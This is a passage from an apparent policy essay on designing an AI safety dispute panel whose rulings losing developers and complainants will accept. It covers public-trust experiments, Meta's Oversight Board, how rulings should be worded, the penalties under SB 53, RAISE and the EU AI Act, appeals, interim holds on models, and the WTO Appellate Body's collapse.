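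Most people won't read the ruling, so their idea of how open the panel was will come from others. De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, an experiment with 1,099 people, found that those who thought a decision was transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept it. But their impression came largely from statements by outside sources, and the actual degree of openness had no direct effect on acceptance. A sentence from METR about whether the panel had hidden anything might therefore affect acceptance more than 80 pages of findings. A developer's press office could also make a panel that published almost nothing seem open, so public acceptance isn't proof of openness.

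Secrecy can also reduce public support. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* reports a survey experiment on a representative German panel in which people supported a policy less when the negotiations behind it were not transparent. Giving the public a right to request documents doesn't make up for this secrecy. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin found in two survey experiments that people who knew about their freedom-of-information rights trusted government agencies no more than others did, or slightly less.

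### Regulators, mayors and judges

The experiment closest to a safety ruling involved three Dutch regulators, which supervise financial markets, schools and health care. For *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues recruited 1,546 adults who roughly matched the Dutch population. Each read about one agency. A control group read only a general description of it. The others read that the agency had caught an offender, given it a year to improve and then imposed a penalty. Some of them also learned how the agency had decided, including its hearings. Some learned the main reason for the penalty, which was to protect vulnerable clients or pupils, and some learned both.

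People who read about the decision trusted the agency more than the control group did, but the group they were in explained only about 2% of the variation in trust. Overall, it made no difference whether they read about the procedure, the reasons or just the result. For the financial regulator, the gain in trust wasn't statistically significant. Participants generally approved of penalties more than of second chances, so some of the extra trust may have come from learning that the agency had punished someone.

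Giving reasons worked better than the other kinds of information only for the school inspectorate. Its penalty was a large fine that would hurt the pupils' education, and participants thought this was the hardest of the three decisions. Explanations may help most when a decision is hard to like, as a ruling against a popular product would be, but one agency out of three is weak evidence.

A Portuguese study, *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, found much larger effects. Before the 2017 local elections, Magalhães and Abril asked 939 people to imagine that their mayor was choosing between restoring neglected heritage sites and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. Participants said which they preferred. The mayor always chose accessibility, but the procedure varied. In the transparent version, the mayor published all the documents on the pros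 and cons before deciding, while in the other, people could see them only afterward and on request. Similar pairs of scenarios tested voice and neutrality. The table gives the total effects on satisfaction with the mayor's office, in standard deviations.

| What varied | Effect of the fairer procedure | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | .42 | .20 |
| Neutrality | .37 | .19 |
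| Transparency | .48 | .20 |

Procedure mattered about twice as much as the result, which reverses the finding of the Swedish experiments that Magalhães and Abril largely copied. Several differences could explain this. Magalhães and Abril measured satisfaction with the mayor's office, while the Swedish team measured acceptance of the decision. Both projects were good causes, so nobody lost much. Magalhães and Abril also compared each fair procedure with a plainly bad one, while the Swedish team mostly compared respectable procedures. Their participants were also volunteers recruited through social networks.

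The transparent mayor published the material before the decision, and a panel could do the same. In that version, people who thought the process was fair cared less about whether they got the result they wanted. Neither voice nor neutrality reliably had this effect. A panel could publish the complaint, the developer's written answer and the complainant's reply before the hearing, with sensitive details removed, while keeping its own discussions private.

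The panel should also write the announcement carefully, since many more people will see it than will read the ruling. Grimmelikhuijsen and Klijn (2015), in *The effects of judicial transparency on public trust*, found that a Dutch television series about judges increased trust in them, especially among people who already knew a moderate amount about the courts. In later experiments on press releases and verdicts, Grimmelikhuijsen and a co-author found that attitudes changed noticeably when people learned about the procedure and had something to compare the sentence with. The press release should therefore say how the panel heard the case and what it decided in similar ones.

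Nearly all these participants were onlookers. There is less evidence about people on the losing side, but it suggests that explanations help. One example is the study of rejected journal authors in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review. In *The open-door policy* (2012), 294 teachers considered an unexplained school decision that put their work in conflict with their home life. The study concludes that explaining such decisions reduces conflict between principals and staff.

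### What published reasons have won from Meta

Vignettes last a few minutes, but a panel deals with the same companies for years. The best comparison is Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. The Oversight Board (2026) describes itself as an independent body of 20 experts. Meta must follow its decisions about individual posts. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta may reject but must respond to.

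In September 2026, Meta's Oversight Board ruled that Facebook had to take down deepfakes of two people, a councillor in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The Board's published decision on the councillor, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, explains that the video contained hate speech against refugees and that Meta was wrong to leave it up.

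Meta loses almost nothing by removing a few videos. Rewriting its deepfake rules could be a heavy burden, but the Board can only recommend such changes. Meta's compliance with the binding decisions is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer would comply if a panel told it to hold back a model.

The recommendations are a better test. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Oversight Board, say in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That percentage is the Board's own count. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) put "implementation or progress" at 74% and said that the Board's method requires Meta to prove that it has made a change.

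That is a high rate for advice a company can ignore, but it includes partial adoption, and a small change of wording counts as much as a new policy. The Board may also avoid recommending things it knows Meta will refuse.

In January 2025 Meta overhauled its fact-checking and moderation policies without the Oversight Board's input. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others then urged the Board's members to resign, in a letter saying that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight" (Engadget, *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*). At its fifth anniversary the Board itself admitted to frustrations, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

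Meta also created the Board and pays for it. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can stop adding more. In 2026 Meta told members that it might stop funding the Board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Platformer's sources said that Meta had already cut the budget significantly and was sending the Board fewer cases. The Board's co-chair confirmed only that Meta would pay for its work through 2028 (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Meta did not disclose the amount, but its previous commitment was at least $30 million a year (Tolomia, 2026).

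Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies, with irrevocable funding, fixed terms for members and published, reasoned decisions. They have a stake in the idea. In October the Board published an open letter to AI builders, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), and Platformer reports that one option for the Board's future is a new entity that would do similar work for other platforms. But they are right that AI companies publish much less than Meta's Board does. They describe the trust that oversees Anthropic as operating in "near-total opacity", and Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not publish its decisions.

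The most useful feature to copy is Meta's duty to answer recommendations. A developer would have to say publicly whether it accepts each one and, if not, why. This gives a panel some influence over matters where it cannot give orders, and the next panel can hold the developer to its answer. A common fund would be better than Meta's funding arrangement because it would stop any one developer from cutting off a panel that had ruled against it.

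### What a ruling should contain

The losing side should be able to find the exact point that decided the case against it. If a ruling starts with ten pages of background and ends with a conclusion "in light of all the circumstances", the losing side has to guess why it lost, and will usually suspect bias.

The ruling should open with the question, in the same words as the notice that started the case, and then state what the panel is not deciding. It should then give the text the panel applied, with its version and date, and each side's reading of it. If the panel chose a reading because of the commitment's purpose, it should say so. It should also say if it resolved a remaining doubt against the developer because the developer wrote an unclear sentence, since a company that lost on a doubt can tell its staff that nobody found it dishonest.

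The ruling should sort the facts into three groups: those both sides accept, those the panel found for itself, and those it couldn't settle. OpenAI and California agree about much of the Hugging Face attack, so the accepted facts might fill most of the ruling in a case like that. For each disputed fact, the panel should state who had to prove it, to what standard, and how sure the panel is. The panel will be tempted to overstate its certainty, as Anthropic's public report did about the speed-up in its research. Admitting a 40% chance of being wrong gives the loser something to use on appeal, but the loser will have a much better argument if the panel hides its doubt and it comes out later.

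The panel should then state the loser's best argument, in a form the loser's own lawyer would accept, and answer it. When it sends out the draft on day 45, it can ask each side whether the summary of its case is fair. People whose identity is at stake tend to look for signs that nobody listened, and a weak version of their argument is an obvious sign. If the panel found an argument difficult, it should say so.

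The panel should publish a list of everything it withheld from the public, including any confidential annex. Each entry would include who asked for secrecy, whether the reason was danger or commercial value, when the secrecy ends, and which side the material helped. For example, an entry might read, "Withheld until December 2027, at the developer's request, because it describes a training method; it slightly favored the developer." A complainant could learn quite a lot from this entry, while a rival would learn almost nothing about the method.

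The panel should state in its ruling what would have changed the result. If it names a test result that would have reversed its finding, the loser will find it harder to imagine winning under a better procedure. The loser can also check its records for that result, and finding it would give clear grounds for asking to reopen the case. Developers may use the same information to work out the least they can do without breaking the rule. Any clear rule has this drawback, and a rule that requires too little should be changed.

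A safety panel should probably publish its members' dissents, though the case for this is less clear. The US Supreme Court publishes dissents, while the EU's Court of Justice issues a single judgment and keeps any split secret. A dissent reveals some of the panel's argument, which the experiments suggest can lower public acceptance. But a carefully reasoned dissent is very different from minutes that show members squabbling, and it shows the loser that at least one member took its case seriously.

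### One dispute, two rulings

Executives won't read 40 pages, so the ruling should begin with a page addressed to whichever side lost. The two examples below involve an invented developer, Northmere, and an invented watchdog, Lantern. In Section 4 of its framework, Northmere promises that an outside evaluator will test each model for ten working days before release. A later version of a model needs a new test only if its capabilities have "materially increased". An evaluator tested the Tern model in June. Northmere then trained it for three more weeks and released it in August without another test, and Lantern complained. The evidence differs between the two examples.

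In this version, Northmere loses:

> To Northmere: You broke section 4 of your safety framework on August 20, when you released Tern without a new outside test. You gave the evaluator the full ten days in June, and the panel found no sign that you meant to avoid a second test. You argued that the extra training changed only how Tern writes. Your best evidence was your instructions to the training staff, which never mention hacking, and the panel accepts that you did not intend to improve that skill. But according to your records, the June version solved 82 of 200 hacking tasks and the August version solved 116. When you ran the June version repeatedly, its score varied by no more than six tasks, so an increase of 34 is material. If the August version had scored within six tasks of the June version, you would have won. The panel has not found that Tern is dangerous or that it has harmed anyone.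 You can end the breach by giving an outside evaluator ten working days with the current version and publishing the result.

In this one, Lantern loses:

> To Lantern: Northmere did not break section 4 of its safety framework. You were right that it released a different version of Tern from the one the evaluator tested, and the public learned this because you complained. You argued that three weeks of extra training could have made Tern better at hacking and that no outsider could check. That was a good reason to bring this case. At your request, the panel's investigator ran both versions on the same 200 hacking tasks. The June version solved 82 and the August version solved 85. Repeated runs of the June version varied by up to six tasks, so a difference of three is no evidence of improvement. The panel can't publish the tasks, because they describe working attacks, but the expert you chose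 has read them and thinks they are a fair test. An increase of 20 or 30 tasks would probably have changed the ruling. The panel has not found that Tern is safe, or that section 4 requires enough of Northmere. If you find that the August version has gained an ability these tasks don't measure, you can ask the panel to reopen the case.

Nobody has tested these passages on people who have lost a real ruling, and Lantern's most committed supporters would probably reject the second one whatever it said. Both passages state the result in the first sentence, because a panel that hides the finding among compliments may spare the developer's feelings, but journalists will miss it or suspect a whitewash.

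The passage to Northmere states what the company did on a particular date and avoids words that describe its character, such as "reckless" or "careless". It acknowledges what the company did properly, states what the panel did not find, and gives the company a way to put things right. The New Jersey nursing homes that rarely appealed against bans on new admissions had a similar option.

A ruling can name the company without naming its engineers, whose names would turn up in searches for the rest of their careers. It should not quote embarrassing internal messages unless the result depends on them. But if the company lied to the panel, the ruling should say so. It should give the false statement, its date, and the record that shows the company knew it was false, without judgmental adjectives.

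Losing complainants need the same care. Calling a complaint "speculative" when the developer held all the evidence would insult the complainant and discourage other employees and watchdogs from coming forward.

### Announcing a case before deciding it

An accusation can damage a developer long before anyone has ruled on it. In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed naming more of the companies it was investigating when it thought this was in the public interest. Companies and politicians objected that a firm could suffer lasting harm from a case that ended without action against it, and the regulator dropped the plan in 2025. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues note that researchers dispute how well naming works even for companies found to have broken a rule, and that its effect depends partly on the kind of company and the rule it broke.

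Complete silence from the panel wouldn't protect an AI developer, because watchdogs such as the Midas Project usually publish their accusations. The public would hear only the accuser's version and the company's denial, and might conclude that nobody is looking into the case.

The Oversight Board has shown how to announce a case neutrally. On December 2, 2026, it said it would examine Meta's decision to disable an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and whose name contained a racial slur (*Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*). The announcement describes the account and the question without suggesting an answer. Meta might still suspect that the Board already has an answer, since MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that in June the Board said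 Meta's process for disabling accounts raised "serious questions".

The Board took a riskier step on October 20, when its co-chairs issued a public statement outside any case, prompted partly by Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" (Oversight Board, 2026). If a case about that account reaches the Board, Meta can object that the co-chairs have already spoken about it. Members of a safety panel should stay out of public arguments about developers, because almost any of them could become a case.

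The best time for a safety panel to announce a case is usually day 14, when the developer's written answer arrives. The panel can then publish the allegation and the answer together, give the hearing date, and state that it has not yet made any findings. If the accusation is already public, the panel should confirm on the first day that it has opened a case and publish the documents later. It should give details earlier only when users need to protect themselves, for example because it has ordered a temporary safeguard on a model they rely on.

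The panel should announce the result as prominently as it announced the case, especially when it clears the developer, since newspapers tend to give an accusation more space than an acquittal. Both sides should receive the final ruling a day before the public does, if they agree to keep it confidential until then. The developer's executives can then explain it to the engineers who built the model before it is in the news.

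## Penalties, appeals and a party that refuses the result

A company that loses a ruling in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). Lawmakers in both states had originally planned much larger penalties. California's was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and New York's figures were once $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

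The European Commission can fine companies only if they broke the rules deliberately or negligently. Its *Article 101* caps the fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. California is suing OpenAI under its unfair-competition law, which allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Xinhua reports that the state also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

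Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 gave revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, which makes the amounts easier to compare:

$17 billion ÷ 92 days ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ $128,000 a minute

| Penalty | Maximum | Time a company earning $17 billion a quarter needs to take it in |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of RAISE | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE, each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
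| California's unfair-competition law, one violation | $2,500 | 1 second |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's turnover | 11 days, if revenue has not grown |

The European fine is capped according to the previous year's revenue, though, so rapid growth makes it small relative to current revenue. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If every quarter of 2025 had been the same, a fine imposed in late 2026 could not have exceeded about $168 million. By then the company was taking in that much within a day.

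The unfair-competition penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the state, the two OpenAI entities would owe about $400,000 between them. If it counted every person whom OpenAI allegedly misled about its safeguards, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a company learns how violations are counted only when it loses, it will think the court chose the method to reach a particular total. Lawmakers could avoid this by defining a violation in advance, for example as one model released without one required assessment.

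### Cheap losses and expensive ones

A developer has little reason to spend years appealing against a $1 million penalty. A small penalty is therefore easier to accept, but it may also make it easier to break the commitment again. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied small fines at Israeli day-care centers. After some centers began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centers dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare.

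A complainant who wins may also feel cheated by a small penalty. If the Midas Project proved three violations by OpenAI under SB 53, the state could collect at most $3 million. Under New York's scale, the maximum would be $7 million if a court treated the second and third as later violations. The group's supporters would probably see such a penalty as permission for OpenAI to carry on.

Large penalties give companies a reason to appeal. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position. Intel challenged the decision, and the EU's highest court ruled in its favor in 2024. A dispute that long over an AI model would continue for years after the model was retired.

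A very small fine deters little. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping tests it promised to run and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The fine would have to reach $200 million before skipping the tests cost as much, on average, as running them. A fine that big would bankrupt many ordinary companies and punish employees who did nothing wrong. Legal scholars call this problem the deterrence trap.

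### The compliance trap

Regulators can try to escape the deterrence trap by adding moral disapproval to the fine, so that executives feel they have done something wrong. In *The “Compliance” Trap*, Parker (2006) studied how Australia's competition regulator did this with cartels, in which companies secretly agree not to compete. Parker found that a skillful regulator can strengthen companies' commitment to the law this way, but only if politicians also treat the offense as serious.

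Australian cartel law lacked that support. Without it, according to Parker, companies are likely to see the regulator's moral message as unfair or stigmatizing, and will probably comply less over time as a result. Big companies are also likely to lobby politicians to weaken the regulator, and most regulators will then avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly. Parker calls this the compliance trap.

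AI safety commitments could easily have the same problem. Many people see a missing risk assessment as a paperwork lapse, and a developer can cite the $1 million penalty cap as evidence that lawmakers agreed. A panel that called the omission a moral outrage would be treating it as more serious than the legislature did. The panel would do better to explain what the assessment was for and what nobody could check without it.

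A regulator doesn't have to choose between being feared and being fair. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, surveyed Australia's largest businesses after Allan Fels, an aggressive and very public chair of the same regulator, had retired. They approached 2,321 companies and 999 replied. Their analysis sorted 898 of them into three groups by what they thought of the regulator:

| How companies saw the regulator | Share | Compared with companies that saw a threat |
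|---|---|---|
| Threatening and not very fair | 46% | |
| Fair but not threatening | 35% | Did less to manage compliance, and their attitudes were no better |
| Strong and fair | 19% | Did about as much to manage compliance, felt a stronger duty to obey and resisted less |

Companies that expected tough enforcement also tended to report a stronger sense of duty to obey the law, which counts against the idea that threats necessarily destroy goodwill. But the effects were small. Even when Parker and Nielsen included each company's size, resources and management, their model explained only about 5% of the variation in resistance. The companies also described their own behavior, and those that already respected the law may have had a higher opinion of the regulator.

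Companies that had dealt with the regulator in the previous six years did more to manage compliance, but were also more resistant and more inclined to look for ways around the law. Likewise, a developer might improve its testing while complaining bitterly about the safety panel.

Some complaints about unfairness are a tactic. Parker and Nielsen warn that powerful companies may use them to weaken a regulator that would otherwise force them to change. A panel can partly separate these from real grievances by asking the developer which step was unfair and what would fix it. A company with a real grievance can usually name a problem the panel can address, such as a refused document or a biased member.

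### Remedies that repair the breach

SB 53 provides a penalty for breaking a safety framework but no order to correct the violation. A developer that pays $1 million for a missing assessment must still follow its framework, but the attorney general would have to use another law, or sue again, to make it produce the assessment. That is a strange result for the complainant, who probably wanted the assessment more than the money.

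The EU AI Act prioritizes fixing problems. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It may first hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter.

Australia's competition regulator has used a similar tool, the enforceable undertaking, since the 1990s. A company promises in writing to take steps such as compensating customers or hiring an outside reviewer, and the regulator publishes the promise. If the company breaks it, the regulator can ask a court to enforce it without proving the original offense. An AI developer could commit in an undertaking to specific tests, a reviewer to check them and a deadline.

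The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has gone further since 2004 by offering mediation in some enforcement cases, including those involving suspected deliberate wrongdoing. After its investigators finish, the company typically has 10 days to ask for mediation through an institute at Cornell University. The mediator helps the two sides negotiate but can't impose a result. If they agree, the Commission turns the terms into a public, binding order, and the company gives up its right to a hearing on it. The Commission often reduces or drops the fine in return for changes such as new training and outside reviews. If the talks fail, the ordinary case resumes.

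| Remedy | What the developer does | What makes it easier to accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | Fixes the breach by a date the panel sets | It ends when the work is done | It may cost less than complying on time would have |
| Enforceable undertaking | Keeps a written promise it drafted with the regulator | The developer helped choose the terms | The complainant may have had no part in it |
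| Mediated settlement | Keeps terms a neutral person helped negotiate | It avoids a finding of guilt | The public may never learn who was right |
| Fine | Pays | It is final and simple | It may leave the danger in place |

For a first breach, a panel should normally order a corrective plan and a fine that the developer pays only if it misses the plan's deadline. This resembles the open-ended bans on new admissions that New Jersey nursing homes rarely challenged. A developer that lied to the panel or repeated a breach should pay a fine as well as correct the breach. Otherwise the cheapest policy would be to skip each test until somebody complained about it.

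### What the public pays for a settlement

The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in 1984 that courts explain what the law means as well as resolving disputes, and that a settlement deprives everyone outside the dispute of that explanation. This would be a serious loss in AI safety, where no neutral body has yet ruled on what any of the main commitments require.

A settlement can also leave the facts uncertain. In 2011 the judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup, in which the bank neither admitted nor denied the accusations. He said he could not tell whether the deal was fair without established facts. An appeal court overturned his decision in 2014, partly because settlements are meant to spare both sides a trial. Both judgments make sense. Companies would rarely settle if they had to confess, but when the facts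 are not established, the public has to trust the two parties who had the most reason to make the deal.

American antitrust law offers a partial answer. The Justice Department has to publish a proposed settlement and take comments, normally for 60 days, before a judge decides whether the settlement serves the public interest. A safety panel could run a similar process in 14 days, publishing the agreed facts, the changes the developer will make and how both sides will interpret the disputed commitment from now on. The developer would admit the facts without admitting a breach. If the parties couldn't agree on what the commitment means, the panel would rule only on that question and impose no penalty.

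The complainant should be able to object to a settlement but not veto it, because a group that wants a public condemnation may reject terms that would make a model safer. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a few complainants a limited version of this right. When a company that builds on someone else's model has complained, the Commission must hear its views before closing the case. The Commission can also reopen a case if the developer breaks its promises, if the evidence was misleading, or if the risk from the model changes significantly. Settlements on AI safety need these grounds for reopening because a model may prove more dangerous than anyone thought at signing.

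### One appeal, quickly

An appeal should deal with mistakes evident in the ruling or the record. The panel may have misread the commitment, made a finding without reasonable evidence, broken its own procedure in a way that could have changed the result, or kept a member who should have stepped down. If the appeal body could weigh all the evidence again, neither side would treat the first hearing as decisive.

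New evidence should go back to the original panel, which knows the case, with no deadline for submitting it. The developer or the complainant should be able to reopen the case without accusing anyone of a mistake.

Either side would have 21 days to appeal, the minimum the Commission gives a developer to answer its preliminary findings. The appeal body would then have 45 days to decide. Three people from a separate list, none of whom sat on the first panel, would hear the case. Since they would mostly deal with wording and procedure, they could be retired judges, which would leave the few available technical experts for the panels that need them.

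Complainants need the same right of appeal as developers, with their costs paid from the common fund if the appeal raises a serious question. Otherwise only developers could get the panel's mistakes corrected, and the rulings would drift in their favor. After the appeal, the parties could still go to court on narrow grounds, and a developer facing an agency's fine could still insist on a full trial, as under the American telecommunications process.

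### Where the model stays meanwhile

A 66-day appeal process still needs a rule for who bears the risk until it ends, and courts handle this differently. Challenging a Commission decision in the EU's courts does not suspend it unless the judges order a suspension. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order to do something new but not an order to stop doing something. SB 53 makes an exception for court orders protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, which stay in force during an appeal.

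For a safety panel, the best guide is which mistake would be easier to undo.

| What the panel ordered | What happens during the appeal |
|---|---|
| Publish a missing assessment | The developer gives it to the appeal body and publishes it only if it loses |
| Add a safeguard to a model in use | The safeguard stays on, since the developer can remove it later |
| Hold back an unreleased model | The hold continues, but the appeal body reviews it within 14 days |
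| Withdraw a model that people rely on | The order waits, unless the panel found a serious and urgent danger |
| Pay a fine | A neutral account holds the money and returns it with interest if the developer wins |

The third row will cause the most trouble, because a developer that wins its appeal can't recover the lost weeks. Suppose holding back a model costs $10 million a day and there is a 20% chance that releasing it would cause serious harm. A 30-day hold costs $300 million. Using the same comparison of costs as for the standard of proof, the hold is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed:

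$300 million × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = $1.2 billion

If the appeal takes 10 days, the figure falls to $400 million. A faster appeal therefore justifies caution in more cases and gives the developer less to resent. Developers and safety advocates both have good reason to pay for more judges.

The Commission can already take urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. Its 2026 regulation lets it keep a model off the market, for example, if a first look suggests a breach and a risk of serious damage. The industry group CCIA Europe (2026) objected that the power in the draft went beyond the AI Act and gave companies no right to be heard. It also warned that a measure against one model could disrupt the many products built on it and might be unworkable for open-source models, which anyone can copy. The Commission kept the power in the final text, which took effect on August 10, according to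 the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The industry group has a point about the hearing. The article that creates the power sets no time limit and has no provision for hearing the developer, although the EU's general rules on fair administration still apply. In competition cases, interim measures last for a fixed period that the Commission can renew. The AI rules should also use fixed, renewable periods, with a hearing in the first week.

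In June 2026, the US Commerce Department set an example to avoid by ordering Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export-control law, and Just Security could not see why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The Cato Institute said the decision seemed disconnected from any reasoned and transparent process. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Nobody had ruled on whether the restrictions were justified, so supporters and critics could keep their original views.

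Courts can also protect the company in the meantime. In a separate dispute, the government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred agencies and contractors from doing business with it. A court suspended the sanctions while the case continued. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, says the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

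### A bill that would make the government go to court

These experiences help explain the draft federal law that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

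According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider how leaving the model available might harm them. The threshold of $1 billion or 50 people does count that harm once, but the harms the judge must then weigh are only those of blocking the model.

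Other critics objected that the evidence would come from evaluators who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected these evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

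Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He described the draft as a translation of the company's published proposals into legal language, and said it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Cimino had dealt with details and missed the central problem, and that companies circulate a bill to show what they are asking for.

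A developer would find it easier to accept an independent judge's order than a minister's, so the bill is right to involve a court. But it wrongly leaves the model on the market while the government prepares a case about an imminent catastrophe. The department should be able to hold a model back for up to 14 days while a judge considers the evidence. The judge should weigh the harm of holding back a safe model against the harm of leaving a dangerous one available. The hold would protect the public before the first hearing, and it would end automatically if the government failed to persuade the judge, so developers would not face an indefinite ban.

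### When the loser won't accept the result

A developer that has lost its appeal can still rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification, but the justification need not be a good one. The law also requires every framework to cover certain subjects, including dangers from internal use, so the developer could weaken its promises on these subjects but not drop them. A panel can order the losing developer to keep the disputed commitment, or an equally protective one, for a year. The order should not be permanent, because the developer may have good reasons to replace the commitment.

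Another tactic is to keep appealing until the ruling no longer matters. Allowing only one appeal, with firm deadlines, removes most of the opportunity to do this, and keeping safeguards in place during the appeal removes much of the motive. The European Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but the time limit is suspended while the case is in court, so a company can't escape a fine by prolonging the case.

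Lobbying is harder to answer, because a company is entitled to argue that a law is bad. A legislature can reduce the temptation to attack the panel after one bad ruling by funding the panel several years ahead and setting a date to review its powers. At that review, the developer can make its case and the complainants can respond. Announcing acquittals prominently would also help, since a panel that appears only to punish will have few defenders in the industry.

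A developer may also leave the market. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law, while Google negotiated and agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023 after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The regulator then published a list of conditions, and the service returned within a month. The list probably did more than the ban to bring ChatGPT back, because OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do.

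A developer can't easily escape safety rules by leaving a market if the regulator's orders cover how it builds and tests its models as well as where it sells them. A company based in San Francisco can't avoid California law by refusing Californian customers. California, New York and Illinois could also agree to accept each other's factual findings, so that a developer would gain nothing by moving its releases from one state to another. They would still have to let the developer argue about what each state's law requires.

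A losing side can do the most damage by disabling the body that rules against it. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments, used to have a seven-member Appellate Body, with three members hearing each case. Every country in the organization had to agree to each appointment. The United States had won many cases there but had long complained that the body exceeded its powers, missed its deadlines and treated its own past rulings as binding. It blocked every new appointment from 2017, and in December 2019 the body was left with one member, too few to hear new appeals.

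The rest of the World Trade Organization's dispute system failed with its Appellate Body because a ruling does not take effect until any appeal is over. A losing government can therefore block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after losing a case that the European Union brought against its ban on nickel ore exports. The EU and several other members had set up a substitute appeal process in 2020, but it applies only to countries that agree to use it.

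An AI safety panel that depended on every developer's consent would be as easy to disable as the WTO's appeal body. No single company or government should be able to block an appointment, and members whose terms have expired should stay until they are replaced. If the appeal body can't hear a case within its deadline, the first ruling should take effect. These rules would have kept the WTO's rulings in force, but they would not have dealt with the American complaints, which other governments partly shared. The panel therefore needs a regular way for losing sides to challenge how it works, and it should publish its answer before the next round of appointments.

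## Testing whether the losing side accepted the ruling

Few losing sides make their objections as plain as the United States did at the World Trade Organization. Most developers and watchdogs that lose will issue a short statement and move on, so the panel will have to find out whether they accepted the ruling. Nearly all the Swedish experiments found that losers think worse of the same procedure than winners do, so if the panel asks the losing side whether the process was fair, the answer will partly reflect how much that side wanted to win.

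### Asking before anyone knows the result

A better method is to ask both sides about the hearing before the ruling, ask the same question afterward, and compare winners with losers.

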